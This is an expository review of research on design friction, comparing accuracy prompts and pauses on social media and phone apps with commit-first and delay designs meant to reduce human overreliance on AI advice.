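# Transferring Social Media Friction Findings to AI-Assisted Decisions

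## Friction on social media and in AI advice

In software, friction is a deliberate design choice that makes an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Social media companies and academic researchers have tried it on people about to share a post or keep scrolling. Designers of AI tools use similar obstacles in AI-assisted decisions, which a person makes after seeing, or being able to see, an AI system's suggestion. This similarity raises the question of how far findings from social media can guide the design of AI tools.

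Friction on social media might be a message asking a user whether she wants to open an article before she reposts it. In AI-assisted decisions, it might be a form that asks a loan officer for his own decision, or a doctor for her own diagnosis, before showing the AI system's recommendation. The user can still repost the article without opening it, and the loan officer and doctor can still accept the recommendation. *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould and Cecchinato, 2016) compares the effect to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still spend the money, but has to wait for the ice to melt and may think again in the meantime.

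Researchers define friction differently. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, include changes that users never notice, such as a platform quietly slowing the spread of a post. Hidden friction doesn't prompt someone about to repost to think, so it has little bearing on the loan officer. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, make reflection part of their definition, in which friction raises the time or effort of getting an AI's output "by prompting conscious consideration of the task at hand". Defining friction only as added time or effort is better because it leaves experiments to test whether a slower action is also a more thoughtful one.

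When an AI recommends refusing a loan, the loan officer can make two kinds of mistake. Overreliance is following an AI's suggestion when it is wrong, as when the officer refuses an applicant who would have repaid. Underreliance is rejecting an AI's suggestion when it is right, as when the officer grants the loan to an applicant who then defaults. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to a 1997 typology of automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two failures misuse and disuse. Some definitions of overreliance also include giving an AI system a task it should not have. Others are narrower. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) focuses mainly on cases where the person would have chosen better alone.

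A loan officer who rejected every AI suggestion would never overrely, but he would also reject correct advice. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, a person who follows every suggestion from a very accurate system may get good results without relying on it appropriately.

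Social media researchers use a similar measure called discernment, the gap between how often people share true content and how often they share false content. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 survey experiments in which people said how likely they were to share various headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control groups averaged 0.396 for true headlines and 0.341 for false ones, a gap of 0.055. Participants who first received an accuracy prompt, a message asking them to think about whether content is true before sharing it, averaged 0.404 and 0.309, a gap of 0.095. An obstacle that lowered both control figures by 0.05 would reduce sharing, but the gap would still be 0.055 and the mix of what people shared would be hardly any better. Counting prevented reposts or rejected AI suggestions is therefore not enough to show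 whether friction makes people more discerning.

### Fast and slow thinking

Both lines of research draw on dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two modes. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring, so people use it sparingly. Cox and colleagues describe most everyday use of technology as System 1 on autopilot, and Garland and colleagues describe people on fast-moving feeds as judging content by similar shortcuts. Buçinca and colleagues apply the theory to AI advice. They propose that, because studying every explanation takes effort, people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow that. Designers who add an explanation to each AI suggestion, by contrast, assume that people will study it and catch the faulty suggestions. On Buçinca and colleagues' view, the loan officer has applied a rule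 of thumb such as "the system is usually right" instead of weighing this applicant's case. System 1 is still useful, since much of an expert's skill is rapid pattern recognition. Designers add friction in the hope that a small obstacle will bring in System 2 when the shortcut would fail.

### Three ways of adding friction

Friction designs for social media and AI advice have enough in common to fit a single scheme. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, reviewed 24 recent human-computer interaction papers and found 73 distinct designs, for uses from phone habits to programming lessons. They grouped the designs by what each one changes for the user, and most worked in at least one of three ways.

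| Way of adding friction | What changes for the user | Example on social media | Example in an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a contribution | The user must supply information, reasoning, a judgment or an action that the ordinary interface would not require | An accuracy prompt has people rate one unrelated headline before they decide what to share | A decision tool asks for the user's own answer before it shows the AI's |
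| Restricting access | Content or a function that would normally be available at once comes late or only on a condition | After 20 minutes, a dialog interrupts the feed and asks whether to leave or continue | A decision tool holds back the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds |
| Reshaping the output | The system presents a different amount, form or arrangement of material, so the user has to read or use it differently | A feed leaves out posts that the platform's algorithm recommends | Colored highlights mark which parts of an AI's text are probably right, which may be wrong and what is missing |

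The AI examples in the first two rows recur throughout the research on AI advice. A commit-first design requires the person's own answer before it shows the AI's. An imposed wait is a deliberate delay before an AI's suggestion appears. Chen and Gero list commit-first design under restricting access as well as contribution, because it withholds the suggestion until the person has answered. If a commit-first design works in an experiment, the reason could therefore be the answer the person had to give, the time it took to give it, or both.

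The scheme sorts designs by how they work, not by their purpose, and the same mechanism can serve opposite purposes. A dialog that interrupts a feed after 20 minutes may succeed when the person closes the app. But Chen and Gero, who later tested six chatbot designs of their own on 24 people, wanted users to keep using the chatbot while staying involved in the task.

### Two origins

The scheme that covers both kinds of friction is recent. Friction in AI advice comes from research on medical diagnosis, and friction on social media feeds comes from interface design and the study of misinformation.

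The medical line of research begins with emergency rooms. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry attributed most diagnostic errors there to faulty thinking rather than mistakes in carrying out procedures. He proposed that doctors use metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, to learn where their reasoning tends to go wrong and train themselves to take a corrective step at that point. A cognitive forcing strategy was originally a mental habit that medical schools and hospitals could teach doctors.

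Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, placed such habits in a larger group of "forcing functions", which they ranked from strongest to weakest. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one there by mistake, a prohibition that goes beyond friction. Next come "if this, then this" rules, then checklists and the practice of ruling out the worst case first, and finally encouragement. The review also describes a practice close to commit-first design that doesn't involve a computer. Some emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, and some ask colleagues to keep their diagnoses to themselves until then. Croskerry and colleagues called correcting biased thinking in general "an inexact science" and knew of no published study of this practice.

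Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea from clinical medicine and tested three versions of it on people receiving AI advice. They use "cognitive forcing function" to mean a step imposed at the moment of decision to make a person reason instead of following a shortcut. This differs from Croskerry's original more than the shared name suggests. A doctor who has learned a forcing strategy chooses to apply it and knows what error it guards against, whereas the loan officer finds the step built into his software and may not know why it is there.

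The other line began as a dissent within interface design, where standard practice was to remove every difficulty from the user's path. Earlier dissenters had made "slow technology" to encourage reflection, including an artwork that composed new sentences from office emails and displayed them in a shared workspace. Cox and colleagues proposed something less drastic, the microboundary, which is a small obstacle before an interaction that keeps a person from rushing from one context to another and gives them a moment to reflect. Some of their examples were devised by users, such as office workers who kept answering work email on Saturday nights and installed a separate app for it so that checking personal mail no longer drew them into work. Other examples are lockouts, which briefly stop a person from continuing a task. Cox and colleagues report that lockouts can improve attention, but that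 people turn to something else if the lockouts last too long.

Misinformation research supplied a different reason for slowing people down. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, argue that many people who share false news could have recognized it as false and would rather not have shared it. In their account, these people did not think about accuracy because a feed draws attention to other things, such as how many friends liked a post or which political side it favors. The accuracy prompt therefore reminds people to consider whether content is true, without judging any particular headline. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) treats such reminders as friction, along with requests to pause before sharing. Platforms had meanwhile been running their own trials, including Twitter's prompt to open an article before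 retweeting it.

Because of these origins, the fields measure success differently. Croskerry asked whether the doctor diagnosed the patient correctly. Cox and colleagues cared, among other things, whether people's behavior matched their own values, as with the Saturday emails. For misinformation researchers, much of the harm falls on people who see what others have shared.

Several authors have since combined the two lines of research. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish four uses of beneficial friction: helping people control impulses, making them question assumptions, prompting them to act, and getting them to value something other than efficiency. Under impulse control they list both the "Read before you post" feature of X (formerly Twitter) and the notice beneath ChatGPT's input box that encourages users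 to verify information. On this account, the woman with the headline and the loan officer face the same problem. Collins and colleagues go further and treat "nudge", "microboundary" and "cognitive forcing" as alternative names for friction, citing Cox for one and Croskerry for another. By 2026 the combined history had become standard background, and *Drag or Traction* (2026) traces a single line from slow technology through microboundaries to positive friction in AI. The shared vocabulary makes it easy to cite a result from one setting in support of a design in the other, but it is not evidence that the designs work for the same reason.

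### The argument from feeds to AI advice

Written out in steps, the inference from social media to AI tools runs as follows.

1. Friction improves what people share on social media and how they scroll.
2. It does this by interrupting automatic action.
3. Overreliance on AI is automatic action of the same kind.
4. Little is lost when people who meet friction decline to act, or act later.
5. People will put up with friction.

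Therefore, friction will improve AI-assisted decisions.

Premise 1 is only about social media, and it combines two claims that need separate evidence, because a person may share more carefully without scrolling any less. Premises 2 and 3 connect it to AI. If friction worked on social media only because an extra tap is a nuisance, people would share less of everything, including false news. A bank could not infer from this whether friction would help its loan officers spot bad recommendations. Dual-process theory makes the connection seem natural because it describes careless reposting and careless acceptance of AI recommendations in the same terms.

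Premises 4 and 5 concern the drawbacks of friction. Friction can stop a person from sharing a true story or taking good advice, and it takes time even when it changes nothing. It can also irritate people until they click through without thinking or abandon the tool. The conclusion holds only if the reduction in overreliance outweighs the underreliance, delay and annoyance that friction adds.

Researchers have also tested friction directly on AI assistance, so designers of AI tools do not have to rely on this argument alone. One test is the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In another, by Collins and colleagues, 100 people answered multiple-choice questions and could ask to see a language model's answer. In one group, people who had outscored the model on a topic in a warm-up quiz had to click a second button, which reminded them of the two scores. That group looked at the model's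 answers less often, with no significant change in accuracy. It also looked less often in biology, where nobody had encountered the second button. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) and Su, Rimell and colleagues' *Who Thinks First?* (2026) extend the tests to AI-assisted writing. The latter study gave 398 people an essay to write. It compared an AI system that would draft text only after the writer had stated a position and a supporting claim with one that unlocked on a matched timer.

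A direct test of a design is better evidence than an analogy with reposting, but the direct tests leave much unexamined. Buçinca and colleagues, Collins and colleagues and Su and colleagues all recruited participants through online platforms for short tasks. Buçinca and colleagues asked theirs to choose healthier ingredients for meals because judges and clinicians are hard and expensive to recruit. Social media researchers have been able to observe people in everyday settings. In one experiment that Pennycook and Rand describe, Twitter users who didn't know they were in a study received an accuracy prompt as a private message, and researchers tracked the news sources they shared over the next 24 hours. The analogy is therefore most useful for behavior that researchers cannot observe in short online studies of AI advice, such as how a loan officer responds to the hundredth prompt of the month.

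## Friction before sharing a post

The first half of premise 1 is that friction improves what people share. Researchers and companies have tested this claim with designs ranging from one survey question to a crime-report form that users cannot submit until they add details. In each test, the effect on true posts matters as much as the effect on false ones.

### Two ways to score sharing

Pennycook and Rand measure discernment as the difference between the sharing rates for true and false posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who include Pennycook and Rand, prefer a ratio in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*. In their example, a user shares 20% of the true posts she sees and 10% of the false ones. If her feed holds equal numbers of both, a third of what she shares is false. An obstacle lowers both rates by five percentage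 points, to 15% and 5%. The difference is still ten points, but now only a quarter of what she shares is false. The improvement compounds if other people share her posts onward at the same rates. After three rounds of sharing, there is one false post for every eight true ones at the original rates, and one for every 27 at the lower rates.

The two scores can also diverge in the other direction. An obstacle that halved both of her original rates would shrink the gap from ten points to five without changing the mix. Looking at true and false posts separately is therefore safer than relying on either score alone.

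### Accuracy prompts

Many accuracy prompts are so light that they barely count as friction. In the 20 survey experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, the prompt came before the sharing task and did not change it. Some participants rated one neutral headline, some answered a question about how much they valued accuracy, and others watched a 30-second video or read digital literacy tips. The 26,863 participants, all in the United States, then said how likely they would be to share a series of headlines. Compared with the control groups, the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% and did not significantly change intentions to share true ones. Pennycook and Rand also report a 72% rise in discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines. That percentage is large because the gap was small to begin with.

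These participants became slightly more discerning, and the interruption alone does not seem to explain it. Pennycook and Rand report that sharing was no more discerning after researchers asked people how funny or entertaining headlines were, instead of how accurate. In the 15 experiments where they could check, accuracy prompts also reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated as least plausible. This pattern implies that a prompt cannot help someone who mistakes a false headline for a true one. In eight experiments with attention checks, the third of participants who failed most of the checks showed no significant improvement.

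All 20 experiments came from Pennycook and Rand's research group. The set includes the group's unpublished experiments, which guards against selective reporting, but outside researchers have had mixed results. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook and four colleagues reported that rating a single headline nearly tripled people's discernment about COVID-19 news. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021), Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no effect, though a small one appeared after they added another 882 people.

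Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, tried an accuracy prompt in one of their three experiments and found no drop in people's willingness to share false posts. They focused on a blunter message, which told participants that people spread lies on social media and to call out fake news. Across the three experiments, this message lowered willingness to share false posts by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. But it also made participants less willing to share true posts and harmless posts that no fact-checker had examined. One explanation the researchers offer is that the message made sharing anything seem risky and not sharing seem safe.

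The wording of a prompt affects which posts people hold back. *Good news or bad news?* (2025) describes a prompt that warned high school students that positive stories were more likely to be false. The students' intention to share misinformation fell, and their intention to share true stories fell by less. Such a warning gives people a rule of thumb that will also lead them to hold back some true stories.

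### Explaining or rating a headline first

A more demanding design makes people write about each headline before they decide whether to share it. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, recruited 501 people online and showed them 24 political headlines, half of them true. One group rated how likely they would be to share each headline, from 1 to 6. The other group gave the same rating, but first had to type a response to "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false."

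For false headlines, the average rating was 2.11 in the control group and 1.79 in the group that wrote explanations. For true headlines, the averages were 2.17 and 2.20, a difference small enough to be chance. The control group had hardly distinguished true headlines from false ones, so writing explanations clearly made people more discerning without making them share less of what was true. In the control group, 57% said they would be likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 39% in the explanation group.

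Explaining lowered participants' ratings by 0.42 points for new false headlines, but by only 0.22 for false headlines they had seen earlier in the session. Fazio suggests that repetition had made those headlines seem truer. She also suggests that explaining may work by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, slowing people down, or signaling that accuracy is expected. Her experiment cannot separate these possibilities, and tests of commit-first designs have the same problem.

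Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested steps that a platform could add to its posting screen. They asked 1,668 participants whether they would share various news claims. Some first had to say whether each claim was accurate, some also had to write a reason in their own words, and some had to choose from a checklist of reasons as well. The accuracy question reduced intended sharing of both true and false claims, but of false ones more. Adding a written reason reduced both again and further improved the ratio of true to false claims. The checklist did not improve the ratio further, although Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think a platform could use the ticked reasons to inform other readers.

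Participants in this study shared fewer claims, and a larger proportion of the claims they shared were true. Unlike Fazio's participants, they also held back some true claims, so whether the design is worthwhile depends on how much a platform values those. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave that decision to the platform, and note that it could get some of the benefit while losing fewer true claims by showing the extra step for only some shares.

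People who have already decided to share a post are harder to dissuade. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested further messages on participants who had chosen to share a piece of disinformation. After a message meant to distract them from their emotions, 66% still shared the post, compared with 70% after a message that asked them to take another perspective and 78% after messages of a kind already in use. All three reductions were significant. But because all these participants had first chosen to share, some might have changed their answer if asked again without any message. The figures also cover only disinformation, so they cannot show whether participants would have dropped true posts as readily.

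### Changes by the platforms

Platforms can record what people actually share, not just what they say in surveys they would share, but they have published little about it. Garland and colleagues collected many examples of friction on platforms for their 2026 review, most of them known from company blogs, news articles and personal correspondence. For instance, WhatsApp limited mass forwarding, and Facebook removed a form that let users invite any number of people to a group at once. They conclude that researchers still know little about how well friction works at different scales.

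Twitter's prompt to open an article before retweeting it is one of the best-known examples, and was meant to discourage people from reacting to a headline alone. Counting how many more people open the article does not measure whether the articles they share are true. Someone can open a false article, believe it and share it with more confidence than before. For other articles, opening the link may be enough to expose a misleading headline. Without separate figures for true and false articles, the prompt is evidence of little more than a platform's ability to add a step before sharing.

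In 2020 Twitter went further and tested replacing the retweet with the "quote tweet", which asked people to add a comment before passing a post on. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, by Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, reports that the test had limited success. Unlike the explanation that Fazio asked for, the comment didn't have to address whether the post was true, so a user could just add a joke or an insult.

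Facebook employees published a more detailed test in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022). When users tried to share a link mentioning COVID-19, a pop-up gave basic information about the website behind the link, directed users to Facebook's COVID-19 page, and offered two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back". A control group of equal size could share as usual.

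Users cancelled 46% of the shares that triggered the pop-up, but they pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases. The other cancellations came from clicking outside the pop-up, which also cancelled the share. Some of these users may have had second thoughts, while others may only have wanted to close the pop-up. Among users who saw at least ten pop-ups, the cancel rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and the tenth.

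The change in what users saw in their feeds is more telling. Views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation fell by 5.25%, while overall views fell by 0.44%. For health links, the falls were 12.90% and 1.53%, respectively. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues take this as support for their idea that people who get more context will reconsider misleading links.

The figures fit that reading, but they also fit a simpler one. The pop-up appeared only on links about COVID-19, which probably made up a larger share of the misinformation than of everything else on the site. If users had abandoned true and false COVID-19 links at the same rate, views of misinformation would still have fallen faster than views overall. Telling the two readings apart would require the cancel rates for true and false links that triggered the pop-up, which the paper does not give.

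### Nextdoor's report form

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, made a more demanding change in 2016 to reduce racial profiling in warnings about "suspicious" people. It replaced an empty text box with questions about what the person was doing, and a pop-up told users to report behavior, not appearance. If a user described someone's appearance, the form asked about hair, build, clothing and shoes, and the user could not continue with only a race. Garland and colleagues report that Nextdoor found 75% less racial profiling and a 50% increase in the number of users who abandoned their reports.

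The 50% increase in abandoned reports is unlikely to explain the fall in profiling simply by reducing the number of reports filed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users who began a report used to give up. After a 50% increase, 30 would give up, so finished reports would fall from 80 to 70, or by about 13%. If people gave up at random, profiling would fall by the same 13%. Random abandonment could produce a 75% fall only if 60 of every 100 users gave up before the change and 90 after it. It is more plausible that profiling became a smaller share of finished reports, either because the people who gave up were disproportionately those with nothing but race to report or because many users wrote better reports.

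However, part of the improvement may come from the form's ban on reports that mentioned only race, which is a prohibition rather than friction. A user whose prejudice had not changed could get past the ban by also describing the person's clothes. Nextdoor never published its studies, so outsiders cannot check how it counted profiling, although former employees confirmed the studies to Garland and colleagues. The two percentages also do not show how many of the abandoned reports concerned real crimes.

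### Friction with and without learning

Jahn and colleagues used a computer simulation to separate an obstacle's effect on how much users share from its effect on the quality of what they share. They adapted an existing model of a social network, in which simulated users follow one another and each has a feed of limited length.

1. At each step, some users become active. An active user has an even chance of writing a new post or re-sharing one from the feed.
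2. Every post has a value for quality and a value for engagement, meaning how attractive it looks to users. The program draws the two values independently, so an attractive post is no more likely than any other to be a good one.
3. A user who is about to re-share meets an obstacle and gives up with probability *f*.
4. A user who does not give up picks a post from the feed, and posts with higher engagement have a proportionally higher chance.
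5. A user who has met the obstacle on an earlier occasion may have learned from it, with probability *ℓ*. In that case the user picks by quality instead of engagement.

When *ℓ* is zero, nobody learns, and raising *f* reduces re-sharing without raising the average quality of posts in the network. With learning, a little friction raises average quality. When *f* is 0.1, the obstacle stops only 5% of all actions, because half of all actions are new posts rather than re-shares. At that level, average quality reaches about 0.41 if users learn half the time and 0.47 if they always learn, an increase of more than a third. Raising *f* further does not help, and quality eventually drops because people who have learned to recognize good posts can no longer share them. Jahn and colleagues also measured how closely a post's popularity followed its quality, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement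 and 0 means none. The result was about 0 without learning, and the highest they obtained was 0.139.

This result reflects the simulation's assumptions and isn't evidence of how people behave. Friction alone fails because step 3 stops users regardless of what they are about to share, and learning succeeds because step 5 assumes that an obstacle can teach people to choose by quality. Fazio's participants differed from the users in step 3, because having to write an explanation made them less willing to share false headlines but not true ones. The simulation does show that the number of shares an obstacle prevents doesn't indicate whether it improves the quality of what people share. To improve quality, a design has to make people treat good and bad posts differently, either immediately or the next time they share.

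Jahn and colleagues' proposed learning step is a short quiz about a platform's rules, which would appear at random when someone is about to share or like a post. They have not yet tested it on real users. The University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025) describes a field test as the next step, on a simulated platform if no company cooperates.

### From surveys to real feeds

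Accuracy prompts are the only design in this group that several independent experiments have tested on real sharing. The first was the Twitter test, which sent prompts by private message. Its subjects had all shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. Pennycook and Rand report that the news sources these subjects shared afterward were significantly more trustworthy. However, the researchers scored whole news sites rather than individual stories.

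*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports two later, much larger tests. A team at Meta ran one on 33 million Facebook users in the United States. For half of them, accuracy prompts replaced about three ordinary ads over three weeks. Academic researchers ran the other on 75,763 active Twitter users who had recently shared low-quality news or certain protest hashtags. They bought ads that showed the treatment group about three prompts a day. Both tests measured what users went on to share. The table compares the results with those of the surveys.

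| Test | What the researchers measured | Effect on false or low-quality content | Effect on other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys pooled by Pennycook and Rand | How likely people said they were to share a headline | 10% lower | No significant change |
| Facebook ads, Lin and colleagues | Posts in the hour after the first prompt, by users who had shared misinformation the week before | 2.6% fewer users shared any | No significant change |
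| Twitter ads, Lin and colleagues | Retweets over campaigns of 8 to 22 days | 3.7% fewer, or 6.3% fewer among users who saw at least one ad | No significant change |

The effects on the platforms were smaller than in the surveys but in the same direction, and they did not come from a general drop in sharing. Lin and colleagues give several reasons to expect smaller effects on the platforms. Survey participants all see the prompt, whereas users can scroll past an ad, and about 40% of the Twitter users assigned to receive the ads never saw one. In a survey, the researchers also know which headlines are false. To identify false content on Facebook they relied partly on an automatic classifier, and on Twitter mostly on ratings of whole websites, so measurement error will have hidden some real effects. People may also be poor at predicting what they would share.

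Other results in the same paper are less encouraging. On Facebook, the effect was no longer detectable over the full three weeks. On Twitter, the number of low-quality tweets fell, but their proportion of all tweets did not change significantly. Another Twitter experiment found no effect on people who had shared low-quality news only in the more distant past. Most users also share no misinformation for a prompt to prevent. In the Facebook sample, 93.5% had shared none in the week before the experiment.

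A more recently published field study shows how hard such small effects are to measure. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter users in 2021 and 2022 with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. The video was a lesson rather than a form of friction. Because of how Twitter matched ads to users, only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen it, so the researchers treat the result more as a failure to deliver the video than as evidence that it doesn't work.

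Their warning about time windows applies more widely. They could get significant effects in opposite directions from the same data, depending on whether they compared the hours or the days around the start of the campaign. The Facebook result in the table is based on a one-hour window. That window makes sense for a prompt that briefly redirects attention, but the finding would be stronger if another team had reproduced it with a window fixed in advance.

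None of these experiments could measure how a whole network changes when many people share a little less. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) estimated this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model of political and news discussion on Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. The model separately determines which posts each user sees and whether the user retweets them. The researchers applied the effect of accuracy prompts, as measured in earlier experiments, to the retweeting part. Simulated users retweeted slightly less, spread their attention over slightly fewer politicians and news outlets, and remained in the same separate audiences. Switching the simulated feed to chronological order reduced retweeting by a similarly modest amount, but widened users' attention and made the audiences less separate.

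Pisani and colleagues did not measure whether posts were true, so their result is not evidence against using accuracy prompts to counter false news. It does suggest that changing what people see can shape a debate more than changing how they respond. Timing also matters. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) tracked 139 popular news articles on Twitter and estimated who was likely to believe them. People likely to believe a false article tended to see it early. In simulations, common platform measures reduced these people's exposure only modestly, and even less if the platform waited more than a few hours to act.

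### Lessons for AI tools

Premise 1 therefore holds for sharing, but in a narrower form than the argument needs. Asking people to think about whether something is true makes them slightly more discerning, and having to explain their judgment may help more. There is no comparable evidence that an extra click helps. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch bad recommendations has more reason to ask "Which facts in this file support a refusal?" than "Are you sure?" The first question resembles Fazio's request for an explanation and the details that Nextdoor required. That it would work better is still a guess until someone tests it on loan decisions, because judging a headline and judging an applicant require different knowledge.

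The Facebook pop-up shows how easily a designer could choose the wrong measure. If officers who saw a confirmation screen backed out of 46% of the AI's recommendations, that figure alone would not show that they had begun to think for themselves. The bank would also need to check which recommendations they had dropped. It can judge those decisions more easily than Facebook can because it knows which past borrowers repaid. In a trial using those borrowers' old applications, it can count separately how often officers accept correct and incorrect advice.

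Lin and colleagues' results also bear on where to add friction. Most Facebook users had no misinformation to hold back, and most recommendations from an accurate AI system likewise contain no error to catch. If 95% are right, friction on every recommendation will almost always fall on good advice. Platforms can target friction by topic or by a user's past behavior. An AI tool would need some other sign that a particular recommendation deserves a second look, and researchers studying sharing have not had to find one.

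The effect sizes are the least useful findings to carry over. The figures of 2.6% to 6.3% come from ads that people could ignore and that left the share button unchanged. An officer cannot skip a required field in the bank's software, so the effect there could be larger. It could also be smaller if the faulty recommendations are more convincing than the false headlines in Pennycook and Rand's surveys.

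## Friction before scrolling or opening an app

According to Premise 1, friction also improves how people scroll. Researchers who study sharing can check whether people hold back more false posts than true ones, but those who study scrolling have no such standard because an outsider cannot tell whether ten minutes on Instagram were wasted. Most scrolling researchers record how often people open an app and how long they stay, and count a fall in either as success.

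### A pause before the app opens

Much of the evidence comes from one sec, a commercial smartphone app that people install to interrupt their use of other apps. A user first picks the apps she wants to use less. If she picks Instagram, this happens each time she taps its icon:

1. one sec covers the screen with a short animation, usually one that guides her through a deep breath. The wait lasts six seconds unless she changes it.
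2. She then sees some statistics on her use and two buttons, one to continue and one to back out.
3. Instagram opens if she continues. If she backs out, she returns to her home screen.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen tested the app on 280 people for six weeks. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that actual openings of the chosen apps fell by 57%. Participants backed out of 36% of their attempts to open them, and also made fewer attempts as the study went on. The drop in attempts happened before the pause could appear, so either people were losing the habit of reaching for those apps or they had learned that doing so was a nuisance.

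The same team ran an online experiment with 500 people and short video clips to find out which part of the design reduced viewing. The option to back out had the strongest effect. The wait also reduced viewing, but a message inviting people to deliberate did not. For sharing, by contrast, questions about accuracy have better support than an extra click. Getting people to leave an app may therefore require a different kind of friction than getting them to judge a headline.

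Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, studied longer use. They recruited 1,039 existing one sec users and analyzed their logs from before enrollment, which covered 13.4 weeks on average. Users backed out of 33% of attempts to open an app. Attempts per day fell steeply for about three weeks and then leveled off. The share of attempts that users abandoned also fell.

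Haliburton and colleagues conclude that people were opening apps less often but more intentionally. One user had at first tapped "mindlessly" but now usually had a purpose. Another had grown so used to the wait that it no longer stopped him as much, which would also lower the share of abandoned attempts. The logs cannot distinguish more intentional use from this kind of habituation. They also begin only when a person installed the friction app, so they don't cover earlier use, and they leave out anyone who had already deleted it in annoyance.

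About a quarter of these users stopped using one sec for two days or more at least once, most often starting on a Friday. When they came back, they tried to open the chosen apps frequently, but their attempts dropped again within hours. Haliburton and colleagues infer that the effect does not outlast the friction.

These users had all decided that they had a problem and chosen which apps to target. One left out Snapchat because he wanted to take snapshots quickly. The friction therefore mostly affected use that people already wanted to cut, so they were less likely to lose something they valued. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since Riedel founded the app and Grüning is its lead scientist, according to one sec's website.

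### The Danish experiment

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) tested a version of one sec on 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The authority recruited them through a survey company and schools, and gave a gift card worth about €54 to those who finished. Unlike Haliburton and colleagues' users, the volunteers had not been looking for a way to cut down. After two weeks of ordinary use, the authority randomly assigned them to one of three designs for four weeks.

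| Group | Step before a social media app opened | How often | Change in daily time on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A six-second breathing animation, then a choice to continue or back out | Every opening | 36% lower |
| Planning | Setting a time limit of up to 45 minutes, with a reminder and a small task for anyone who wanted more | Every opening | 31% lower |
| Reflection | Picking a reason for opening the app and a current feeling from two lists | Every fifth opening | Little change |

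The experiment had no untreated group, so the changes could partly reflect the time of year or being in a study. The reflection group reduces this concern because its members took part in the same study over the same months and barely changed. However, that group is a poor test of reflection because its members saw their questions only a fifth as often as the other participants encountered their interventions.

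Teenagers in the waiting group opened social media 59% less often, but their average session grew by 40%. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same experiment, interprets the fewer, longer sessions as a shift from automatic checking toward deliberate use. The teenagers could also have stayed longer to avoid another six-second wait.

The teenagers' satisfaction with social media, well-being and sense of control did not change, so the argument that the reduction was an improvement depends on when it happened. In the waiting and planning groups, use during school hours fell by about 40%. The gap between the last use at night and the first use in the morning grew by about 15 minutes, which may have meant more sleep.

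### Changes inside the feed

Other designs let people in and then change what they see. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*, Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020) recruited 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them. For two weeks, one group had to type their reason for visiting each time they opened the site on their laptops. After one to three minutes, a banner showed what they had typed and slowly grew until they pressed a snooze button. A second group saw Facebook without its newsfeed, and a control group saw it with a white background instead of a gray one.

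With the goal reminders, median daily time on Facebook fell from about 27 minutes to 15, and median daily visits fell from 29 to 11. Hiding the feed cut scrolling by 73% but did not significantly reduce total time on Facebook, and some students in that group spent the time messaging friends instead.

The researchers recorded only laptop use, and 86% of the students with goal reminders said the reminders had affected how they split their Facebook use between laptop and phone. Some had moved their messaging to their phones, so part of the measured drop was probably a shift between devices. The control group also reported less overuse than before, which suggests that just joining a study about distraction affects how people describe their habits.

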